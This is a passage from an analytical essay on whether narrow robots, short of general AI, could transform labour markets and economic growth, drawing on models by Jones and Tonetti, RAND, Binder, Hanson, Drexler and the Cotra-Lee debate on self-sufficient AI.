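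This is strong evidence that narrow robots can transform one field within a few years. The change probably meets the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels of transformation. It doesn't meet the sector threshold, because remote-controlled drones change how people fight but still need people to control them full-time. Ukraine needed so many pilots and technicians that in 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones.

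Civilian robots are unlikely to spread the way drones have in Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. An army will accept that failure rate when the drone costs a few hundred dollars and the target costs millions, but no hotel would accept it from a robot that makes beds. Governments also bought most of the drones, and nobody had to prove that they were safe around people. Drones support the view that manufacturers can expand production very quickly when buyers are desperate and the parts already exist, though a humanoid's parts are far more complicated.

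### From factory arms to mobile robots

No country's factory robots have come near the sector or society threshold. In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the German study, Südekum, Dauth and colleagues attributed the loss of about 275,000 manufacturing jobs over twenty years to robots. That was nearly a quarter of the total decline in manufacturing jobs, but only about 4% of the number that existed at the start. Robots did take over most spot welding in modern car plants, but that is one task in one industry rather than a large occupation.

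The effects might have been small only because there were so few robots. If each robot eliminates 3.3 American jobs, about 10 million robots would eliminate 34 million jobs, equal to a fifth of the country's workforce. Ten million is twice the number of robots in all the world's factories. But Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that jobs and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread. The 3.3 figure also comes from fast arms that each did the work of about three people, whereas a slow mobile robot might do the work of only one.

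Mobile robots might raise productivity more than robotic arms did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, integrators, the specialists who install robots, are scarce, so they and the robot makers keep much of the gain that would otherwise lower prices and create jobs elsewhere. If robots needed less help from integrators, more of the savings might reach customers.

On the other hand, displaced workers might have fewer other jobs to move into. German services could absorb the young people whom factories no longer hired partly because robots couldn't do service jobs. Makers of mobile robots now hope to automate some of the jobs that grew, such as cleaning and security. If robots entered factories, warehouses and hotels in the same decade, growth in service jobs would probably make up for less of the loss in factory jobs than Dauth and colleagues found.

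The speed of automation would matter too. Careers last roughly forty years, so about a quarter of workers retire in a typical decade. German manufacturers lost about 4% of their jobs to robots over twenty years, which they could manage mostly by hiring fewer young people. An occupation that lost more than half of its work in ten years could not shrink through retirement alone, unless demand for the work grew a lot. Many people in it would have to change jobs in mid-career. The best guide to how they would fare is the experience of the German workers who had to leave their plants.

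## How much growth comes from automating part of the work

Factory robots may have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth in rich countries. World growth would have to rise by about six percentage points to meet the growth threshold. Robots that did far more of the work would add more to growth, but not in proportion to the work they did.

One AI forecaster guessed that machines now do at least 90% of the industrial work that people did fifty years ago, and pointed out that world growth hadn't come close to doubling. Another replied that if ten people can make what used to take a hundred, output per worker in manufacturing rises tenfold, but total output becomes only a few times larger because manufacturing is only part of the economy.

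Even that may be too high, because people probably won't buy ten times as many goods. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers make goods, 80 provide services, and automation makes the goods workers ten times as productive. If all 20 kept making goods and people bought everything they made, total output at the old prices would be 2.8 times as high. But if people want goods and services in the same proportions as before, two workers can make the old quantity of goods and the other 18 can move into services. Then 82 workers produce what 100 used to, and total output rises by only 22%.

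### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Services hold back output in this example because they still need as many people as before. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. A problem at one point in a chain of production can waste good work everywhere else. His favourite illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, although other parts worked. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) uses the idea to help explain why income per head in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest.

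Weak links limit the gains from a technology. However fast a computer is, for example, someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones points out, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

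The economist William Baumol described an effect in the 1960s that is now called Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, they can pay more, so schools and hospitals must also raise wages to keep their staff. But a teacher can't teach many more children than before, so education becomes more expensive and takes a growing share of spending. As a result, industries with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy, and overall growth depends increasingly on the slow ones.

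In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient, journalist Ramani and AI researcher Wang imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy may only double in size. This happens if half the workers start in each trade and people want articles and buildings in fixed proportions, because nearly all the writers then move to construction.

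Ramani and Wang conclude that the hardest tasks limit how much AI can change the economy. They doubt that growth could speed up greatly unless machines get much better at handling physical things, since housing, transport, energy and health care all involve a lot of physical work. This is partly an argument for robots, which could do physical work that chatbots can't. But teaching, management and the physical tasks robots still couldn't do would continue to limit growth.

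Spending on computers fits the theory. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on computers as they got cheaper.

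### If robots worked for free

A simple model gives the general case. Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks and people do all of them. If *y* is the amount of each task that gets done, total output is

output = (average of *y*^((*s*−1)/*s*) over all tasks)^(*s*/(*s*−1))

Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *s* is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. When *s* is below one, no amount of one task can fully make up for a lack of another.

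Now suppose robots do a share *b* of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. Because the exponent inside the bracket is negative, those tasks drop out of the sum and no longer limit output. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/(1−*b*) times as much labour as before. Putting this into the formula gives

new output ÷ old output = (1−*b*)^(−1/(1−*s*))

When *s* is zero, this equals 1/(1−*b*). If robots do 40% of the work, 60 people can produce what 100 did, so 100 people can produce 1.67 times as much.

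How large *b* could get depends partly on how much of the economy's work is physical. Jones and Tonetti assume, as a round number, that half of labour income pays for cognitive tasks, which leaves half for physical ones. On that assumption, robots that took over four fifths of physical work would do 40% of all work, and robots that took over one fifth would do 10%.

| Share of all work that robots do for free | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
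|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times (1.1% a year) | 1.16 times (1.5%) | 1.23 times (2.1%) |
| 20% | 1.25 times (2.3%) | 1.38 times (3.2%) | 1.56 times (4.6%) |
| 40% | 1.67 times (5.2%) | 2.07 times (7.6%) | 2.78 times (10.8%) |

The yearly figures spread the gain over ten years and are in addition to the growth the economy would have had anyway. After ten years, the extra growth stops unless robots learn more tasks.

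Economists don't know the exact value of *s*. Studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines typically find an elasticity of around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti think the right value for tasks is the same or lower, because those studies also include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March.

### What real robots would do to these figures

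RethinkX's example robot costs $10 an hour, a third of a $30 hourly wage. If robots at that price did 40% of the work as fast as people, output would rise by 36% when *s* is zero and by 45% when *s* is 0.5, compared with 67% and 178% with free robots. Most of the gain in the table's bottom right corner therefore comes from assuming that robots are free.

The model also assumes that displaced workers find new jobs at once and do them as well as the people already there. If nobody moved, robots that did 40% of the work would raise output by 67% when *s* is 0.5. They wouldn't raise it at all when *s* is zero, just as extra wheels don't help a car factory that has run out of engines. Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation for desk work and find that if AI did a third of the economy's work for free and everyone else carried on as before, output would rise by less than a fifth when *s* is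 0.3, and by half when it is 0.5.

People who move into other work also need offices, tools and vehicles. Until firms have built more of these, the largest gain in the table shrinks from 2.78 times to about 2 times in a standard growth model where buildings and equipment earn a third of all income.

Robots may also take over low-paid work first. The model weights each task by what employers pay for it. If robots did a fifth of a country's working hours, in jobs that paid two thirds of the average wage, that work would account for only about 13% of the wage bill. A country could therefore cross the society threshold with a smaller gain than the one in the table's middle row.

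Some simplifications make the gain look too small. The list of tasks is fixed, which excludes any new kinds of work that robots could make possible. The simplifications also exclude any speedup in research, which might be the most important effect.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when those become cheaper. Switching doesn't immediately raise productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterward, as machines keep improving at the task much faster than people would have. The model also treats research as a set of tasks, so automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation.

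To measure how fast automation has spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, however much they improved at the ones they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

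If automation continues in this way, growth speeds up for decades, but very slowly. The January version put output per person in 2040 only 4% above what steady growth would give, and 19% above it in 2060. Jones and Tonetti warned on the first page that the paper was very preliminary and that the numbers would change. They were especially unsure about ChatGPT's estimates, which they called the "weak link" in their results.

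The numbers changed slightly between versions. Jones and Tonetti's March version, still marked preliminary, gives gains of 3% by 2040 and 13% by 2060. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give 4% and 15%. In all three versions, a continuation of past automation has almost no visible effect on growth within ten years.

Two other runs show what might speed up growth. In the January version, a one-time 25% rise in research productivity increased the gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%. The March version added a more extreme case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth in that case approaches 10% a year by 2040, and in the May slides it reaches 13%.

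### Weak links or slow automation

In the simple model, free robots that do 40% of the work raise output by 178% over ten years when *s* is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's January forecast uses the same *s* but has a gain of 4% over twenty years. The weak-link effect is equally strong in both, so something else must explain the difference.

Much of this growth comes from the pace of automation. To take over 40% of human work in ten years, machines would have to take over about 5% of the remaining work each year, three times the historical rate. At the historical rate, they would take over about 16% in ten years, and robots that cost nothing would add 3.5% a year to growth instead of 10.8%. If weak links held back growth more, with *s* at 0.3, that figure would fall by only one point, to 2.5%.

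Most of the remaining difference comes from what the figures include. Machines have been taking over human tasks for decades, so ordinary growth already includes the benefit of automation at about its historical rate. Jones and Tonetti's 4% is only the extra output from automation speeding up, while the simple model's figure includes everything that robots add.

The March version uses the same elasticity, 0.3, in its slow and fast cases, so the two forecasts differ because of how fast machines improve. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines improve at the usual pace for American business, but gets close to 10% by 2040 if they improve at the pace of the computer industry. Weak links explain why output stays limited even when robots are free.

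Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, instead attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, which it gives as 0.2 in the latest version. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy rather than human labour, and growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building, will probably need people for at least several decades.

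The performance of current robots supports Jones and Tonetti on this point. A robot that fails to finish nearly half of its attempts at three household chores is far from being able to rewire a building, and 2030 is only a few years away. The blog post's forecast also assumes robots that can do nearly any job, so it isn't evidence that narrow ones would have the same effect. Jones argues that growth speeds up greatly only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. In the version of the model where people must always do a few percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

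### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is the closest published comparison of narrow and general AI. It models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions, called Tool World and Agent World.

In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that never replace a worker. They make human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, and the researchers' discoveries then make everyone else more productive. In Agent World, general AI can do any job in production or research at least as well as a person. In the most optimistic simulations, one agent does the work of ten people in production and twenty in research. Firms get more agents by buying computing power, and between 2026 and 2030 the number of agents can start to grow faster than computing power.

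Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy grew by an average of 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. A few very fast simulations raised the Agent World average, and the median there was 4.6%. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. The two scenarios usually began to separate clearly within 10 to 15 years, so much of the difference would come after a ten-year deadline.

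Partial automation added little growth even in Agent World. When AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World, but when they made up more than 90%, it was at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. Sytsma's explanation is that each new discovery takes more effort as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge number of agents can keep up.

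Agent World probably overstates how much general AI would increase growth. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, that displaced workers cause no disruption, and that agents are perfect substitutes for people, which leaves no human weak links. However, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World in about 2% of simulations, because its agents were inefficient and it had too little computing power.

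Robots hardly feature in either version. Sytsma describes agents in production as "robot labor", and a footnote treats hardware such as robot bodies and sensors as part of what an agent contributes. But the number of agents depends on computing power, so the model leaves out the work of building arms, motors and batteries for additional agents. A narrow robot that replaces a hotel cleaner fits neither version, because tools in Tool World never replace anyone and agents in Agent World can do everything.

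Tool World's extra 0.2 points a year is a poor estimate of what narrow robotics could add, because factory robots alone may already have added more. RAND's comparison better supports the claim that AI which only assists people would change growth very little.

### Who would gain

If robots worked for free and everyone could change jobs easily, all the extra output would go to workers, and wages would rise as fast as output. But real robots have owners who expect a return, and many displaced workers can't easily switch to another kind of work.

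A variation on the simple model shows how much this second problem matters. Suppose half of all workers do physical tasks and can't do anything else, and *s* is 0.5. If robots that cost nothing take over four fifths of the physical tasks, the people who did them move into the remaining fifth. Output rises by 92%, but pay for physical work falls by about 85%, while pay for desk work rises to 3.7 times its old level. If robots take over only a fifth of physical tasks, pay for physical work falls by about 5% and pay for desk work rises by 49%. Real labour markets are less rigid, but the example shows that a large gain for the country can come with a severe loss for half its workers.

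In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna modelled how wages change over time as robots improve. They treat robots as capital that can replace workers, and ordinary buildings and machines as capital that makes workers more productive. In their model, better robots compete with people and wages fall. Investors earn high returns, so they buy more robots, and later more of the buildings and machines that both robots and people use. That investment eventually raises wages above their old level, but this can take generations. A country that adopted robots quickly might therefore see wages fall, but not recover, within ten years.

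Inequality grows in all the main versions of their model, partly because they assume that only owners of capital and skilled workers save. Less skilled workers therefore own none of the robots that compete with them. If these workers held shares in robot companies, or if governments taxed the profits and distributed the revenue, the same robots could make the country richer with much less inequality.

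*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about average pay. The share of American income that goes to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The paper estimates that further automation would reduce this share again but raise the average wage, because output would grow by more than enough to offset the smaller share. It adds that pay could still fall in some industries and that inequality would probably rise, since relatively few people own most of the capital.

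Automation's effect on an occupation may depend on whether machines can do all of the work. Jones compares radiologists with Uber drivers. Ten years after a famous prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists, there are more of them and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Uber drivers mostly just drive, so a self-driving car can do nearly all of their job. By this reasoning, a robot that only carries trays might raise a care worker's pay, while one that can clean a whole hotel room would probably lower a cleaner's pay.

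### Could this reach the growth threshold?

For world output to double in eight years, it would have to end up 58% higher than it would at the present growth rate. In the simple model, free robots would have to take over 37% of the world's work in that time if *s* were zero, or about 20% if *s* were 0.5. Even the lower figure is roughly the society threshold for the whole world, and reaching it would take more than three times as many robots as makers would build in ten years on the doubling path.

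If robots cost a third as much as human labour and did a fifth of the world's work within ten years, they would add 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. The world economy would then grow by just under 5% a year, about half the growth threshold. Narrow robots could therefore transform society, judged by who does the work, without raising growth to that threshold.

Most of the published forecasts also fall short of the threshold. Jones and Tonetti expect almost no change by 2036 if automation continues as it has in the past. In RAND's Agent World, which includes general AI, growth is on average fast enough to double output in about twelve years, though the fastest simulations go well past the threshold.

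The run based on the computer industry passes 9% a year in the 2030s, but it starts in 2020 at 4.7%, more than twice the long-run American average of 2.0% a year per person. If the same acceleration began in 2026, growth would reach only about 7% by 2036. That growth would also apply only to the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Even if American growth were 13% and the rest of the world stayed at 3%, world output would grow by only about 5.5% a year.

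Robots would add far more if AI had already made desk work free. When *s* is zero, free AI that did all the desk work, which is half of the total, would alone double output. Free robots that did 40% of the work would alone raise it by 67%. Together they would do 90% of the work and raise output tenfold, the same figure the forecasters gave for factories. Most of that increase would come when the robots arrived, because physical work would by then be the main weak link. But an AI that could do all desk work for next to nothing would be AGI by the economic definition, so this growth wouldn't come from narrow robotics alone.

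## Whether robots could multiply without general AI

If robots took over a fixed set of tasks, output would grow faster for a while and then return to its old growth rate. Growth could stay much higher if robots also did all the work of making robots. A factory staffed by robots could build a second factory and the robots to run it, and the two could then build two more. Factories staffed by people can't multiply this way for long, because each new one needs workers and people take about twenty years to grow up.

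### Why more machines aren't enough today

A building firm with only one driver gains very little from a second excavator. A whole economy similarly gains little from adding machines without adding workers, because the elasticity of substitution between the two is probably no higher than one. Rich countries have therefore grown mainly by making each worker more productive.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic models predict if machines can replace workers. In the simplest model,

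output = *A* × machines + *B* × workers

If we count output in machines, *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 0.5, nothing wears out, and owners turn all the output into more machines. The number of machines then grows by half every year, even with a constant population and no new inventions. Inventions that raise *A* increase the growth rate.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Millions of artificial researchers could speed up discovery if they could usefully work in parallel. But some experiments take a long time however many researchers there are, and factories would still need people to make the researchers' inventions.

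This seems promising for robots, since they are built for production. The mathematics does not require a single general AI, so a large collection of narrow machines would be enough if more machines could always make up for a shortage of people. That condition is demanding, because production includes the work of the engineers, buyers and managers who keep a factory running.

Trammell and Korinek also consider machines that can build more machines but can't fully replace people in making consumer goods. In one version, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which machines multiply. If that fraction were a third and the number of machines grew by 60% a year, consumption would grow by about 20% a year. But this version holds only if the elasticity in consumer industries is exactly one. If it were lower, production of steel and machine tools could grow enormously while lessons,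 meals and medical care became only slightly more plentiful.

### Comparing a factory's output with its cost

The number *A* determines how fast robots could multiply, and there are two main attempts to estimate it. In the simpler one, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar at Forethought compare the value of American manufacturers' buildings and equipment with the value those manufacturers add in a year. They give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. Both figures should be in trillions, since manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy of more than $25 trillion, but the mistake doesn't affect the ratio. So manufacturers take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

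Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a doubling time of two years, which ignores compounding. If each new factory started work as soon as it was paid for, doubling would take about 1.4 years, or 1.7 years if 7% of the capital wore out each year.

Davidson and Hadshar then make several adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio ignores people's wages, which make up very roughly half of production costs. On the other hand, automated factories could run day and night, and superhumanly capable AI managers might cut the doubling time to between a quarter and a half of what it would otherwise be. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less. A second method, based on how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost, also gives about a year, but they trust it less. For comparison, they say the world's stock of robots most recently took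 six years to double.

The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. Its largest weakness may be that it measures everything in dollars. Some of the value added by American factories comes from making breakfast cereal and medicines, and a cereal plant can't produce a lathe.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder deals with this problem by tracking what each industry needs from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

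American government tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which industry also has to make.

The next step uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose every industry grows by 10% a year. Each must then produce enough to supply the others, replace what wears out and provide 10% more buildings and machines for every industry. A higher growth rate requires more investment, and above some rate the industries can't produce enough to meet it. The calculation gives that maximum rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

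Binder finds that this economy could double its physical output about once a year. Output grows much more slowly today, mainly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be of little use now because there would be nobody to work in them.

Several allowances make the doubling time longer:

- **Construction delays.** Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, which is expensive when they could otherwise have doubled in a year. With delays included, the economy still doubles in well under two years.
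- **Consumption.** If people consumed half of all output and reinvested the other half, output would double about every 20 months.
- **Resources.** Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels at today's costs, output would double in closer to two years than one. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would make little difference.

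Binder says growth would not slow significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of everything the economy would have to make. Chips could still cause a delay in practice, since the most advanced ones depend on specialised equipment with long lead times.

The calculation is good evidence that steel, energy and factory space would not rule out such growth, but much weaker evidence about when the growth could start. The tables describe a mature automated economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy mostly provides consumer goods and services, and has few autonomous robots and not many of the machine tools needed to make them.

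Binder therefore also models the transition, starting from AGI that arrives today. Electricity generation is already large and expensive to expand, so in the model it takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. At first, investors compete for machinery and building workers, so physical goods become more expensive and factories may even hire more people. At that pace, if full automation became possible in 2031, electricity output would have doubled only once by 2036.

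In this model, the number of robots rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. By comparison, makers who started with 100,000 robots a year and doubled output annually would reach 20 million a year only in the ninth year. Binder's planners can direct the whole economy's spare capacity to growth, while real robot makers have to find customers and suppliers first.

### The work that narrow robots would leave

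Both estimates assume abundant AI that can do the thinking as well as control the machines. Forethought's relies on "abundant AI cognitive labour", and Binder's starts from AGI. With narrow robots, people would still have to do much of the thinking, such as designing the next factory, deciding where to put it, ordering parts from hundreds of suppliers and finding out why a batch of bearings keeps failing. They would also have to repair the robots and deal with problems the robots couldn't handle, such as a jammed conveyor or a delivery of the wrong screws.

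If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, growth is limited even in the simple model with free robots. When people must still do a share *h* of the work, output can grow to only 1/*h* times its old level before workers run short, even if everyone moves to the tasks that robots can't do.

| Share of work people must still do | Largest possible output, compared with today | Number of doublings |
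|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't matter much. If one task in twenty were not yet automated, output could grow twentyfold before those tasks became a problem, and by then somebody would probably have automated them. This is reasonable if AGI is available to work on those tasks, but less convincing for narrow robots, because many of the remaining tasks would need general intelligence.

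Narrow robots would also leave people far more than one task in twenty. In American manufacturing, roughly half of employees work in production jobs such as assembly, welding and machining, and about a tenth move materials. The other 40% are mostly managers, engineers, office and sales staff, and repair technicians. If robots did four fifths of the production and moving work and left the exceptions to people, they would do 48% of all the work. Manufacturers could then only about double their output before running short of workers.

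To keep doubling output every year after that, machines would have to take on half of the remaining human work each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate is about 1.7%.

The limit is slightly looser than the table suggests. Design work doesn't grow in proportion to output, because engineers can use the same plans for ten identical factories. Industry could also recruit people from elsewhere. About 22 million Americans work in manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, which produce most of what a growing machine economy needs. If half the work still needed people, output could double with the existing staff and double again if another 22 million joined them. But the second doubling would take about one in seven other American workers, many of whom would need years of training to repair machines or run a building site.

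AI that did the desk work would remove much of this limit, but the growth would then depend as much on that AI as on the robots.

### What Hanson claimed

Some AI forecasters think the boom could start before AGI, and one credits the idea to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In their view, fully automating manufacturing means automating the construction of factories as well as the work inside them, which probably requires advanced AI but not AI that matches people at everything. Factories could then expand quickly and bring new products to market much sooner.

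The closest match in Hanson's own writing is *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, which describes small general-purpose plants that make most goods in or near people's homes. The plants diagnose and repair nearly all of their own faults with little human help. In the most radical scenario, a plant can also copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson doesn't say that any of this requires human-level AI. His plants, however, build with atomic precision and are not factories full of robots. He also considers the design problem very hard and the radical scenarios less likely than the mild ones.

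Elsewhere, Hanson links rapid growth to AI as capable as humans. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog, he argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the economy grows slowly because the human workforce does. With substitutes for almost all workers, output might double every month or so. He thinks such a jump would fit the past, since farming and industry each made the economy double far faster than before. But two earlier jumps are weak evidence of when another will come or what will cause it.

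Hanson's doubling time looks too short for present technology. He says in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but Davidson and Hadshar's figures imply about two years for American manufacturing. Hanson's median date for human-level AI is 2150, so he isn't predicting this boom within a decade.

Hanson even argues against the narrower version of the idea. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he writes that a breakthrough limited to manufacturing wouldn't speed up growth much, because manufacturing makes up less than 10% of American output. But a general replacement for human labour would have a huge effect, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries.

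Binder would reply that a machine economy can keep expanding without automating doctors or lawyers. This is true of physical output, which Binder measures and which matters most for weapons and energy, whereas Hanson is talking about the total value of what people buy. Robots that multiplied without replacing teachers or nurses could therefore transform a country's industry and military power long before its citizens felt twenty times richer.

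Another AI forecaster doubted that manufacturing could do without people entirely before AGI. Some of the work involves using general knowledge to make new plans, then changing them as circumstances change. If engineers built narrow systems for all of these tasks, they could presumably connect them into something close to AGI. One reply was that production work and factory construction seem to be heading for automation, while design and management don't. That may well be right, but people would still have to do the design and management, so growth would stop at the limit in the table.

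*The Autofac Era*, a speculative essay, makes the bolder prediction that, without AGI, AI will automate almost all mental work within about three years and almost all physical work soon afterwards, with output doubling every one to three years. But the essay's definition of AGI requires a system to have its own motivation, and the machines it describes do nothing unless people give them goals. Those machines would easily be AGI by the economic definition.

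### Machines that don't need hands or general minds

The best case that robots could multiply without AGI relies on redesigning the work. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoids are a poor choice for mass production, because factories already do most of it with simpler machines that each make one movement. If a product needs 1,000 movements, a line of 1,000 simple devices could replace 1,000 general robots. If each device also costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

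Such lines are rare outside mass production because people have to design every device. Drexler expects AI to take over much of that design, after which computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could make the parts. Factories would need far fewer workers, though some would still assemble unusual machines and do other odd jobs. This plan requires much less of robots than most others do, but more of AI. The software would have to be much broader than a program that designs one kind of gearbox, because designing a production line for any product is a large part of an engineer's job.

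The loop might not require automating the whole economy either. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that thoroughly automating a few activities might be enough, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing. Narrow robots also work best in mines and factories.

However, even a few activities need many suppliers. A mining robot needs bearings, lubricants, cables, tyres and chips, and the factories that make these need their own supplies. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay proposing a machine that could copy itself from purchased parts, says that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself completely is the entire economy. Hanson (1999) similarly argues in *Dreams of Autarky* that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and he doubts that they will soon give it up for self-sufficient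 production.

A robot factory can buy what it doesn't make, but if its suppliers still depend on people, those people limit how fast it can grow. Suppose nine tenths of the work in a supply chain needs only a tenth of its former workers, and the remaining tenth isn't automated at all. People would still do 19% of the original work, so output could rise only about fivefold with the same number of workers.

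### The most automated factories

Engineers have aimed to build self-reproducing factories since at least the 1970s. According to the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Japan's industry ministry supported a study of "unmanned manufacturing" from 1973 to 1976. The study's goals included factories that could expand, find their own faults and reproduce themselves.

A few factories can now run almost without people for limited periods. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run for up to a month with nobody present. But FANUC employs thousands of people to design, sell, install and repair its products. The plant also buys many of its components, so its robots do only some of the work of making a robot.

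In 2012 Philips made electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands with 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth of the number at its sister plant in China. If every industry could match that reduction, output could grow about tenfold before workers ran short. But shavers suit automation unusually well, because a factory makes millions of nearly identical ones.

Siemens's electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, has increased its output more than tenfold since 1989 with a roughly constant staff of about 1,200. About three quarters of its production runs automatically. A factory can evidently increase its output a great deal without more workers or AGI. But tenfold growth over three decades is only about 8% a year, and it took continual work by the plant's engineers. The plant might have grown faster with more demand for its products.

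The last few tasks can be hard to automate. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production. Robots loaded the machine tools, and other machines cleaned and measured the finished parts. The equipment commonly ran for six hours or more without help, but some cells needed frequent attention, and the company still needed people. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the evidence from the larger plants.

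### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

The strictest test of whether machines can multiply is whether they could carry on if all humans died. Ajeya Cotra calls AI that passes this test "self-sufficient". It would have to run its own power plants, mines, chip factories and robots, repair them all and keep expanding. In a published debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says she thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

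Repair is one of Lee's main reasons. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out isn't worth using. Lee also points to unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that AI might also learn well enough to start from the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply could apply to narrow systems, but the second describes something close to general intelligence. Cotra's forecast also allows for superintelligent AI that invents tiny self-replicating machines, so it is weak evidence of what robots could do without AGI.

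They also disagree about how many people would be needed just before full self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. The same is true of jobs that involve replacing cables on telephone poles or crawling under floors.

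Lee's position still allows for large economic growth, because he expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest. If that happened throughout the economy, output could grow 20 to 100 times before workers ran short, even though AI would still depend on people. Growth over the next ten years therefore depends on how quickly machines could reach 95%, and Lee expects slow progress because of his experience with driverless cars and delivery robots.

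Cotra and Lee agree on some of the evidence that would change their minds. Lee would expect faster change if cheap, reliable humanoids spread rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. Cotra would expect slower change if robot control stopped improving over the next few years. She also wants researchers to go through the whole chain of AI production, from mines to power plants, and count the people it still needs. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions.
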